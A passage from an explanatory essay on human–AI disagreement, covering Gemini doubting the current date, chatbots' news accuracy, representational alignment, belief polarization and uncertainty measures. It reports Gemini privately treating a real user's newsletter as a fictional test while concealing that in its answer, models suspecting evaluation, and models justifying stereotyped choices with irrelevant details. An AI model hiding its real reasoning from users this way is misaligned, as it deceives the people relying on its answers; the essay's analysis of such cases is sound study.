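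Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with out-of-date instructions from Google. That can't be the whole explanation, because the review also describes a case in which Gemini's instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit an issue, and a summary of its reasoning showed it treating the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in the future. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as invented. None of this appeared in the answer, which gave her the edits she had asked for, so a person who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect a disagreement.

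A model's apology doesn't prove that it has changed what it takes as fact. In April 2025, a user posted an exchange under the title *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. Gemini had earlier reasoned that the 2025 dates in the user's files came from a faulty computer clock. When the user asked what day it was, Gemini apologized for its error and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

### When is it reasonable to reject the evidence?

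Language models process a lot of text that isn't true. Their training data include novels and satire, users ask them to play along with imaginary situations, and developers train and test them on invented cases. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes inventing news articles and presenting them to a model as search results, such as a report that a SpaceX Starship launch failed when it had succeeded. This is meant to teach models to rely on search results instead of memory, but a model trained this way would also have seen many false articles presented as search results. There's no evidence that Google trained Gemini 3 like this. Blair guessed that heavy training on tests had made the model too ready to treat any situation as a test. When she gave it an ordinary coding task and asked for the probability that it was being evaluated, its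 answers ranged from 10% to 65%.

A system with that history can reason correctly and still doubt a report. Suppose a model gives a startling event a prior probability of 1%, and a user pastes in an article reporting it. If the event happened, 20 in every 1,000 users would paste in such an article. If it didn't, one in 1,000 still would, as a joke, a test or part of a story. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, and the probability rises to only about 17%. If only one user in 100,000 would paste in an invented article, the ratio is 2,000 and the probability rises to about 95%. A system that often meets forgeries should therefore doubt an article that should convince a reader who seldom meets them.

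More articles from the same user add little evidence, because a user who can forge one can forge more, but a report from a separate source helps. If the model ran its own search and found an independent report with the same ratio of 20, the odds would become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. That may be why turning on the search tool worked for Karpathy when supplying many articles hadn't. But the review mentions another user for whom Gemini 3's answers still expressed doubt about the date after it had searched.

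Gemini's reasoning about the date starts from the wrong prior. A low prior makes sense for a startling event but not for a later year, because companies release models months after the training data end, and people use them for months or years after that. A model whose data stop in 2024 should assign a high probability to a real user writing in 2025 or later, so the date was the most likely claim in Karpathy's message.

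A model can also misjudge how often people forge evidence. Invented prompts may be common in training and testing but rare among people who want a newsletter edited, so a model that assumes the same rate in both situations will reject far too much. The "dead giveaways" that Gemini found in real Wikipedia entries are evidence of forgery only if they appear more often in forged pages than in real ones. If Gemini would have found some in any page, finding them should not have changed how likely it thought forgery was.

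A model still need not accept everything a user pastes in. How much weight models give to a user's unsupported claim is a separate question, and if they gave it too much, anyone could change what the models treat as fact.

### What a search brings back

When a chatbot searches the web, it replaces an old fact with whatever it finds, which may be wrong. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for a false claim that over a third of the population had signed. Copilot took the same claim from AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that in a test by the startup Forum AI, four leading chatbots cited state-controlled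 media in 35% of their answers to foreign policy questions.

But a chatbot can cite a source without accepting everything in it. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked how many signatures a petition against Taiwan's president had, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

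Two sources can also disagree without either being propaganda. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in February 2026 that put 2,100 questions about that day's BBC reporting to six chatbots in six languages. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The audit marked this wrong because it tested whether chatbots could find what the BBC had reported. A reader of the BBC article would disagree with the chatbot, though both would be relying on published figures, and the audit doesn't establish which figure is more accurate.

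Substitutions of this kind caused 33% of the wrong answers, and another 39% occurred because the chatbots found nothing relevant. When a chatbot found the right article, it nearly always took the right answer from it. The best systems, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, scored about 95%. Average accuracy was between 89% and 91% in five of the languages but only 79% in Hindi, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17% when the chatbots answered without options.

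Chatbots have become much better at keeping up with recent events. In October 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported on a BBC study in which they struggled to keep up with Europe's leaders and the new pope. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on five recent facts, and all three knew that Spain had won that summer's World Cup. But Claude, with search available, still named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest, although the company had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Five questions are too few to rank the systems, but the mistake suggests that little about an answer that was correct a few weeks earlier would prompt a model to search.

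### Before and after a correction

On the day a false claim starts to spread, there may be no reliable source for a search to find. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has been testing chatbots at this stage. Just before publishing an article about a claim, its reporters write a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini, then ask it again once the article is out.

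In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok identified a video of a fire near Glasgow's main station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name and a date in October 2024. One Gemini model called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. The count doesn't give an error rate for everyday questions, because Full Fact asked only about claims its reporters had already chosen to check.

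Corrections often worked. After the articles appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. With a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers using Full Fact's articles, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. Grok had also attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the correction, it dropped the quotation but then said Mamdani wasn't the mayor. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* recounts a blogger's argument with ChatGPT about whether Mamdani was mayor that April, more than a hundred days after he took office.

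OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had reached the models through a channel meant for software developers, which can behave differently from the consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The links may help explain the errors, since a model that can't open a picture has to rely on text about it, but such a model should answer that it can't tell. Google also reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran this test after Full Fact had got in touch, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before the corrections were online.

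Slower changes also cause errors. Staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers in their report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, were reliable, but some presented an old policy or figure as current, and others gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A person in Scotland might dispute such an answer by citing the Scottish rule, when the chatbot's rule is correct only elsewhere in the United Kingdom.

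### When the person has the wrong fact

The machine is right in many disagreements. Half of the questions in the NPR test took a false story for granted, as a user who believed it would. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. In fact, Russia had shelled it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. They did less well on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, but it came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI gave no warning until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

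A chatbot can also detect a person's mistake and still answer as if it were true. The Stanford audit changed a single detail in some of its questions about US and Canadian news, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of these false premises in its reasoning, but only 55% of its final answers were correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%. Grok 4 flagged only 59% of the false premises but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because its searches often turned up the true facts anyway.

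According to Stanford HAI, about half of the American adults who get news from chatbots say they have seen information there that they believed was inaccurate. These disagreements are therefore common, though the figure doesn't establish who was right. People's knowledge also goes out of date, and it has no official cutoff. A safety officer who learned the European rules on lead before February 2024 could make the same mistake as Llama. The engineer who watched a crew replace the bearings could also be wrong if, while she was on leave, another crew found the new ones faulty and put the old ones back. She would have no record of the second job, so she would need to ask before concluding that it never happened.

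## How can they represent the same situation differently?

Two parties can accept the same facts about a bridge and still describe it in different terms. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call this representational misalignment, a difference in the concepts the parties apply to the same things and in the relations they see between them. The researchers distinguish it from divergence, a difference in the probabilities the parties assign to claims.

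Their example is Galileo's dispute with Pope Urban VIII. Galileo held that the sun is at the centre of the universe, and the Pope held that the Earth is. Suppose Galileo's credence in a central sun was 0.95 and the Pope's was 0.05, so that their divergence on that proposition was 0.9. But early sun-centred and Earth-centred models predicted nearly the same positions for the planets in the sky, and the two men would have given almost the same probability of an eclipse on a given date. Anyone who compared only their forecasts would have concluded that they agreed about the solar system.

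An engineer and a monitoring system can represent the same bridges differently and still agree on the probabilities. Both might give every bridge in a county a 1% chance of collapse, the engineer by considering how each structure carries its load and the system by matching age and traffic to past failures. Their forecasts would differ only when something happened that one representation includes and the other leaves out, such as a flood eroding the ground around a bridge's foundations.

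Oktar and colleagues describe two people who agree that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about making them compulsory, because one trusts academic research less. A researcher who asked them only where vaccines come from would find that they agree, and could not explain why they disagree about compulsory vaccination. In another pair, one person credits scientists with vaccines and the other credits companies, yet both support compulsory vaccination because each trusts the institution they have in mind.

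How misaligned two parties appear therefore depends on how much a researcher measures. According to Oktar and colleagues, if the researcher could compare everything in two minds that bears on a judgment, parties who matched completely and reasoned alike would never disagree. Parties who didn't match could still agree, as the astronomers did about eclipses.

### Stars that never change size

Stars look the same size all year. People who believed the Earth was at the centre took this as confirmation, because in their model the distance to the stars never changes. People who believed the sun was at the centre had also predicted it. In their model, the Earth is closer to a given star at one time of year than six months later, but they thought the stars were so far away that this would make no visible difference to their size.

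Suppose someone who thinks the stars are close gives the observation a probability of 1 if the Earth stands still and 0.1 if it moves. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a 70% credence that the Earth stands still rises to about 96%. Someone who thinks the stars are very distant gives the observation a probability of 1 either way, so the ratio is 1 and their credence doesn't change. Both can truthfully say that their model predicted the result, but the first person, who is wrong about the distance, becomes more confident in the false belief that the Earth stands still.

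Measuring more stars in the same way wouldn't have helped. Oktar and colleagues point out that observing Venus could help, unlike observing most stars, because the rival models made different predictions about it. In the traditional Earth-centred model, Venus is always nearer to us than the sun is, so it can never look almost full. Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does. This didn't show that the Earth moves, because the astronomer Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, predicts the same phases.

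### How the same evidence can drive two parties apart

Sometimes seeing the same evidence moves people's beliefs further apart. Psychologists call this belief polarization. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can be rational, though many have treated it as a sign of irrationality. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, and Bob thinks Jones does. Both see that white is winning, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

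In another example, two doctors know that a patient has either disease 1 or disease 2. They agree that a high cholesterol reading is most likely if the patient has disease 1 with low blood sugar, or disease 2 with high blood sugar. As an illustration, let the probability of a high reading be 90% in those two cases and 10% in the other two. Doctor A starts at 60% for disease 1 and thinks low blood sugar is 80% likely. For A, the probability of a high reading is 74% under disease 1 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% under disease 2. Doctor B starts at 40% for disease 1 and thinks high blood sugar is 80% likely, so for B the probability is 26% under disease 1 and 74% under disease 2. When the reading comes back high, A's probability for disease 1 rises from 60% to 81%, and B's falls from 40% to 19%.

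Neither doctor has made a mistake. A second cholesterol test would increase their disagreement, but a blood sugar test would reduce it. If that test showed low blood sugar, A would end up giving disease 1 a probability of 93%, and B would give it 86%.

Jern and colleagues work out when the same evidence can move two parties' beliefs in opposite directions, if the parties agree on what depends on what, and how strongly, and differ only in their starting credences. If the evidence depends on the disputed hypothesis alone, both parties must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, like the patient's blood sugar or who has the white pieces. When the researchers assigned random probabilities to cases of this second kind, beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials.

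Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies. One found that the penalty deters crime and the other found that it doesn't, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. Jern and colleagues suggest that each reader may have believed that most experts were on the other side, and that experts tend to find what they expect. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that the penalty deters crime and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. She can attribute the study that found no deterrence to bias, and on their figures her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob, who starts at 20% and also thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with him, falls to 12%. They don't claim that the participants reasoned this way, only that the result doesn't prove them irrational. *Rational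 Irrationality* (2016) fits models of the same kind to experimental data on beliefs about climate change.

Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under the standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization is irrational if the parties can predict it, whatever their background beliefs. Alice's figures show why. Before she reads anything, she should think there is about a 40% chance that the studies will conflict, which would take her to 88%, a 30% chance that both will support deterrence, which would take her to 96%, and a 30% chance that both will go against it, which would take her down to 54%. The weighted average is about 80%, where she started. If she expected to end up more confident on average, she should already have been more confident. Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can still be rational, but has to give up the standard assumptions to argue for it.

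The two doctors share a set of concepts, so strictly speaking their representations match and they disagree over a fact about the patient. Oktar and colleagues also use the term "misalignment" for some similar cases, such as when two people hear the same source but one assumes it tends to be right and the other assumes it tends to be wrong. The doctors' dispute would be much harder to settle if doctor B had no concept of blood sugar. B would still read the cholesterol result differently from A but couldn't say what the difference was about, and neither would think of ordering the test that could resolve it.

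### Comparing two sets of similarities

A brain and a language model have no parts that correspond one to one, so nobody can compare their representations number by number. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how similar the same items are to one another in each. Researchers choose a set of items and obtain a dissimilarity score for every pair, say from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. A person can rate the pairs. For a model, researchers can calculate the distance between the lists of numbers that two items produce inside it. They then correlate the person's scores with the model's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores increase together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

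This method ignores differences that don't affect the pattern. Two people might have quite different experiences when they look at something red, but if both find red closer to purple than to green, and so on for other colours, they count as aligned.

Take three animals, with these invented dissimilarities:

| Pair | Person | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin and cow | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dolphin and shark | 0.7 | 0.2 |
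| Shark and cow | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both columns have a mean of about 0.633. The person's figures differ from it by −0.333, 0.067 and 0.267, and the machine's by 0.167, −0.433 and 0.267. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives −0.0133. Dividing this sum by 0.231, the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences, gives a correlation of about −0.06, or practically no relationship.

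The person seems to group the animals by ancestry and the machine by body shape. They agree that a shark is not a cow, and both might be certain that a dolphin is a mammal, so they could easily give the same answers on a quiz. The difference would show when they had to guess about something new. If they were told that dolphins carry a newly discovered virus, the person might look for it next in cows and the machine in sharks.

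The figure of −0.06 depends on both the method and the choice of items. Correlating the rank order of the pairs instead of the dissimilarities themselves, which is also common, gives +0.5. Adding a bicycle, which both parties rate at 1.0 from every animal, raises the ordinary correlation from −0.06 to 0.43, although neither party has changed its view of dolphins. A high score may therefore show only that both parties separate animals from vehicles. Three animals are also far too few for a real study. Fifty items would give 1,225 pairs, but the score would still describe those items and not the parties' concepts in general.

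There is also no single human representation to compare a machine with. A study of words for common animals and politicians, described in a draft of *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), estimated that people hold 10 to 30 variants of even simple concepts, and found that they wrongly assumed others shared their own. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), people also differ in how they represent social groups and ideas such as war and taxes, and mismatched word meanings predict miscommunication. A machine that matches the average of many people's ratings may not match any one of them.

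Training a machine to give the answers people want doesn't necessarily make its representations more like theirs. The 2023 draft cites 2022 research in which training models to reproduce human labels made them more accurate but could leave their similarity judgments less like people's. The training data and objective mattered, while the model's size and design had almost no effect. Oktar and colleagues have the same worry about chat assistants, whose developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. They cite a 2023 experiment that gave language models ambiguous stories about a crime with two suspects. The models consistently picked the suspect who fitted a racial or gender stereotype, even when the researchers swapped the suspects' descriptions, and then justified the choice with irrelevant details. These were early models, but the worry applies to later ones too, because a difference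 is harder to detect in a system that has learned not to voice it.

### How people judge disagreement

People's judgments of how much they disagree with someone depend on more than the difference between their credences. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults to rate three claims about science, religion, politics or morality on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The participants then saw where 12 invented people stood on the same claims and rated how much they disagreed with each person.

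The gap between the two positions predicted these ratings fairly well, but the predictions improved considerably when the researchers added how extreme the participant's own view was. Participants with extreme views tended to give ratings nearer the ends of the scale. Adding whether the other person was on the participant's own side and at least as extreme improved the predictions a little more. Extremity also improved predictions of how warm, competent and unbiased the other person seemed. Two earlier experiments in *Are Disagreements Just Differences in Beliefs?*, with 60 people each, also tested whether divergence was enough to explain such judgments.

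Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo offer one explanation that involves representational misalignment. Someone with an extreme view on vaccines may expect a moderate to differ on many related matters, such as public health and personal freedom, and so may be judging the moderate's whole outlook from one answer. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it used invented people, not AI systems. Still, it gives an engineer reason to doubt that her sense of how strongly a system disagrees with her measures the gap between their probabilities.

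### When one party lacks a concept

A system with no category for something may still hold all the information it needs to work it out. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make this precise. They represent a party's concepts as a list of features, and its description of a situation as a list of numbers that give the strength of each feature. They call a matrix T a linear ontology translation from the machine's concepts to the person's if, for every possible situation x,

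T × (machine's description of x) = (person's description of x)

Each of the person's features must therefore be a weighted sum of the machine's, with the same weights in every situation.

Suppose an AI system records the strain on the upstream side of a bridge pier, u, and on the downstream side, d. An engineer thinks about the average load, (u + d)/2, and the tilt, u − d. The system has no feature for tilt, but both of the engineer's quantities are weighted sums of u and d, so the system's readings can be translated into her terms. For example, readings of 260 and 140 give an average of 200 and a tilt of 120.

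Now suppose the system stores only the average. It records 200 for both a pier with readings of 200 and 200 and one with readings of 260 and 140, although the engineer sees no tilt in the first and a dangerous tilt in the second. No rule can recover that difference from the number 200. Teaching the system the word "tilt" wouldn't help either, because it needs another measurement.

A translation can also exist without being linear. Suppose the system records cracks and road salt each as 1 or 0, and the engineer's concept of corrosion applies only when both are present. A bridge with both has the description (1, 1), which is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear translation would have to give that bridge the sum of the values for a bridge with only cracks and a bridge with only salt, which is 0 + 0 = 0, but the engineer's value is 1. The rule "cracks and salt" gives the correct translation,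 but no weighted sum does. In general, a linear translation exists exactly when every linear relation among the system's descriptions also holds among the person's corresponding descriptions.

Lang and Forré concentrate on linear translations because researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly in language models. One tool they mention, the sparse autoencoder, uses a linear step to convert a model's internal numbers into features that people can often recognize and name. These successes don't guarantee a translation for the concept at issue in a particular dispute. The model also has to be capable enough. Lang and Forré give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. A model too weak to work out whether the hypothesis is true could still explain what it means, but would have nothing inside it to translate into the answer.

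A person may also have a concept and fail to apply it. Lang and Forré describe a reviewer who knows what a security flaw is but misses one in a piece of code. A translation that is accurate about the code would include the flaw, and the reviewer would deny it, so the two parties would disagree about a fact rather than about concepts. To predict what the reviewer believes, a translation must also reproduce what she overlooks. Lang and Forré call this requirement belief-compatibility. To meet it, they suggest prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of the model, and they describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal.

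Some concepts are guaranteed to be translatable between two parties who make identical predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call the parties Alice and Bob and ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be. Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, either of two well-separated portions is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion reveals nothing more about the other. Any variable with which Bob fully explains the connection between the portions must carry all the information they share. That includes the temperature, so his variable determines it even if he has no word for it.

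Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has this guarantee only if her variable meets both conditions. Bob might, for instance, use the complete state of the left-hand portion as his hidden variable, since that trivially accounts for whatever the two portions share. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if the left-hand portion determines it. Bob could also use the complete state of the right-hand portion, so that portion must determine Alice's variable too.

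Without the guarantee, translation may work in only one direction. If Bob knows that a coin lands heads 61% of the time, he can tell Alice with near certainty which side will come up more often in 1,000 flips. But Alice can't tell him the 61% figure if she knows only that the coin lands mostly heads.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many sets of observations have no variable that meets both conditions. They still think concepts converge a good deal in practice, and their evidence is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that different AI systems seem to arrive at similar internal representations. But their proof covers only parties who already make the same predictions. That excludes an engineer who worries about scour and a system with no category for it, because the two give different probabilities of collapse after a flood.

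## Why do they assign different probabilities to the same claim?

A person and an AI system can accept the same facts, describe the situation in the same terms and still give a claim different probabilities. They may have different priors, or they may disagree about how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, can measure how much each difference contributes.

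Take an alarm that goes off in a boiler room. According to the rule, the probability of a gas leak is

P(leak given alarm) = P(alarm given leak) × P(leak) / P(alarm)

The formula for "no leak" has the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second removes P(alarm) and leaves

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

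log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

The building's caretaker has a prior of 1% that there is a leak, and thinks the alarm is 5 times as probable with a leak as without one. When it sounds, her odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of 4.8%. The monitoring system has a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 20, so its odds go from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%.

| | Caretaker | System | Gap |
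| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds before the alarm | −4.60 | −2.20 | 2.40 |
| Log of the likelihood ratio | 1.61 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Log-odds after the alarm | −2.99 | 0.80 | 3.78 |

The total gap is 3.78. The priors account for 2.40 of it, or a little over 60%, and the evidence accounts for 1.39 (the parts add up to 3.79 because of rounding).

In percentage points, the share of the disagreement that comes from the priors depends on which number the caretaker changes first. If she first adopted the system's prior, she would go from 4.8% to 36%, and the priors would seem to explain 31 of the 64 points separating her from the system. If she first adopted its likelihood ratio, she would go to 17%, and changing her prior would then add 52 points. In log-odds, the priors contribute 2.40 in either order.

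The smaller part of the disagreement is sometimes worth settling too. If the caretaker evacuates the building whenever she thinks a leak is at least 10% likely, adopting either the system's prior or its likelihood ratio alone would make her evacuate. If her threshold is 20%, only adopting the system's prior would.

To agree on a prior, the caretaker and the system need to know how often buildings like this one leak. She may be thinking of every building she has looked after, while the system counts only those with old pipes. To agree on the likelihood ratio, they need to know how often this alarm sounds when there is no leak. Both might expect it to sound in 90% of leaks, but she puts the false alarm rate at 18% because cleaning spray sets it off, while the system uses 4.5% from the manufacturer's tests.

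The prior depends on where the calculation starts. The system's 10% may already include a drop in gas pressure last month that the caretaker never heard about. If the calculation started before the drop, part of the gap between their priors would count as a difference in evidence instead. The calculation goes wrong if either side counts the same evidence twice. If one faulty sensor triggers the alarm again and the system treats the second alarm as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 20 again and reaches 98%.

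When both sides give new evidence the same likelihood ratio, the gap between their log-odds stays the same, though it may no longer matter. If a technician's meter detects gas and both give that a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the caretaker's probability rises to 98% and the system's to 99.95%. Their log-odds still differ by 3.78, but both would evacuate.

### "30%" and "between 10% and 60%"

The two sides may also express uncertainty in different forms. Suppose ten similar alarms have gone off before. One was a leak, four were false alarms, and the records of the other five are lost. The system gives the probability of a leak as "between 10% and 60%", because anywhere from none to all of those five could have been leaks. The caretaker guesses that two of the five were, and says 30%.

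Whether they contradict each other depends on what the range means. If it only gives the possible share of leaks among the ten alarms, her 30% is compatible with it and adds a guess about the lost records. But the range could also mean that the evidence supports nothing more precise, and then they disagree about what the records justify, though not necessarily about the leak. A figure of 70% would contradict the range on either reading.

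If the threshold for evacuation is 5%, both would evacuate. If it is 20%, the caretaker still would, but the system's range extends above and below the threshold, so the system needs another rule, such as acting on the worst case. Two systems with the same range but different rules could give opposite advice.

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another measure, the belief function, in the 1960s and 1970s. It spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, so it can give weight to "leak or no leak" without dividing that weight between the two. Here "leak" gets 0.1, "no leak" gets 0.4, and "leak or no leak" gets 0.5 for the lost records. The *belief* in a leak is the weight that supports it, 0.1, and its *plausibility* is all the weight that doesn't rule it out, 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

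These figures match the ends of the range, but the two methods can respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a leak detector is now sounding. It works properly 95% of the time, sounding if there is a leak and staying silent if there isn't, and is stuck on for the other 5%. The probability that it would sound is 1 if there is a leak and 0.05 if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Updating on this evidence raises the low end of the range from 10% to 69% and the high end from 60% to 97%.

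Dempster's rule treats the alarm as a second set of weights, 0.95 on "leak" and 0.05 on "leak or no leak". It multiplies every old weight by every new one and assigns each product to the outcomes that both weights allow. That puts 0.575 on "leak", 0.02 on "no leak" and 0.025 on "leak or no leak". The remaining 0.38 comes from combining "no leak" with "leak", which is contradictory, so the rule discards it and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1. The belief in a leak is now 93% and its plausibility is 97%.

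Two systems with the same records and the same detector therefore arrive at "69% to 97%" and "93% to 97%". The wider range still allows for the possibility that all five lost alarms were false, while Dempster's rule uses the new alarm to assign most of the uncommitted weight. The wider range seems more reasonable here, because the new alarm provides no information about what the lost records contained.

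A person or program can be uncertain about a claim without assigning it a probability. *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) describes a student, Maria, who knows that the solar system has eight planets but can't name any of them. When her teacher asks which is the largest, she is uncertain, but she has no credence in "Jupiter is the largest" because she has never heard of Jupiter. A medical program can be similarly uncertain if it looks for proof that a patient has a disease, finds no proof either way, and stores the question as open. Converting the open question to 50% would create a disagreement with a doctor who says 5%, even though the program had assigned no probability.

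*Beyond quantification* argues that some professional uncertainty can't be reduced to percentages, and gives the example of a physician wondering whether to document possible domestic abuse. Part of the physician's uncertainty is about what they ought to do, and that could remain even if they knew the facts.

### Chance and ignorance

Two parties can give the same probability and still be uncertain for different reasons. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) illustrates both with requests to a chatbot. If a user asks about an economist without saying which one, the chatbot can reduce its uncertainty by asking. If the user tells it to choose A or B at random, the request is clear but the result is still unpredictable.

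A single probability combines uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to missing knowledge, as *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024) points out about predictions from Bayesian models. A person who knows that a coin is fair and an AI system with no information about its bias may both give heads a probability of 50%. After ten heads in a row, the person's probability for heads on the next flip should still be 50%, but the system's should be 92% if it started by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

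Knowing less can even make a danger seem less likely. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses predicting whether two satellites will collide. In a simplified version, they collide if one passes within 10 metres of the other. If an operator knows only that it will pass within 20 metres, with every point equally likely, the probability of a collision is 25%. If the tracking is so poor that it could pass anywhere within a kilometre, the probability falls to 0.01%, because the 10-metre circle is a much smaller share of the possible area.

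An engineer who sees that the tracking is bad may want to move the satellite, while a program that uses only the 0.01% collision probability recommends leaving it alone. The low figure may be correct, since most satellites that pass somewhere within a kilometre of each other miss. But better tracking could raise it sharply, and a program that reports only the probability doesn't show this.

In principle, a machine could report uncertainty due to chance separately from uncertainty due to ignorance, but the methods for doing this are unreliable. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2026) argues that widely used methods overestimate the part due to chance and underestimate the part due to ignorance. For instance, a program that predicts leaks without using the age of the pipes may count failures caused by age as random.

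*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests a system that gives restaurant reviews separate scores for the two kinds of uncertainty. The system classed a review describing superb food and atrocious service as a case where more training data would help. But people could also disagree about whether such a review is positive overall, which more data wouldn't settle. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (2025) finds that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other and lose their meaning when a model can ask the user questions.

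### Three readings of one model

Three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model measure different things. The first is to read the probabilities the model computes for its next words, the second is to ask it for a number, and the third is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree.

The probability a language model gives an answer depends on the wording as well as the facts. Suppose a model is asked where gas is escaping and gives 40% to "boiler room", 35% to "the boiler" and 25% to "kitchen". The first two answers name roughly the same place, so that place gets 75%, though neither wording gets more than 40%. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping repeated answers by meaning, but a model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it every time, so a consistent answer can still be false. A model can also state its confidence as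 a number, but that number is itself text, and training can push it up or down.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on science questions. They grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, answered only about 30% of expert-level chemistry questions correctly. The gap was 51 percentage points for its stated confidence, 59 for a measure that combined three repeated answers, and 29 for the probability of the first word fragment. The same model could therefore appear severely or only moderately overconfident, depending on the measure.

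The best result, 22 points, came from asking the model to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without having it answer them. The researchers suspect that producing an answer interferes with judging it. But on high-school biology, where the model was right about 90% of the time, the gap was 10 points with this method and only 2 with ordinary stated confidence. The three models they tested also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, though their accuracy was similar. A company that tells its chatbot to act as an expert may therefore raise the chatbot's stated confidence without improving its accuracy.

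These models are old, and Smolin and Wilder's more recent experiment found that the strongest models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well. But it still matters what a probability refers to. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the term "construct drift" for computing uncertainty about one thing and using it to support conclusions about another. For example, someone might treat the probability of the words "boiler room" as the probability that the boiler room is leaking.

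### Unsure about different questions

People and models are often unsure about different questions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues compared 30 small open models with people in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). They measured people's uncertainty by how evenly answers were spread over the options and, for some questions, by how long people took to respond. For the models, they used several measures based on word probabilities.

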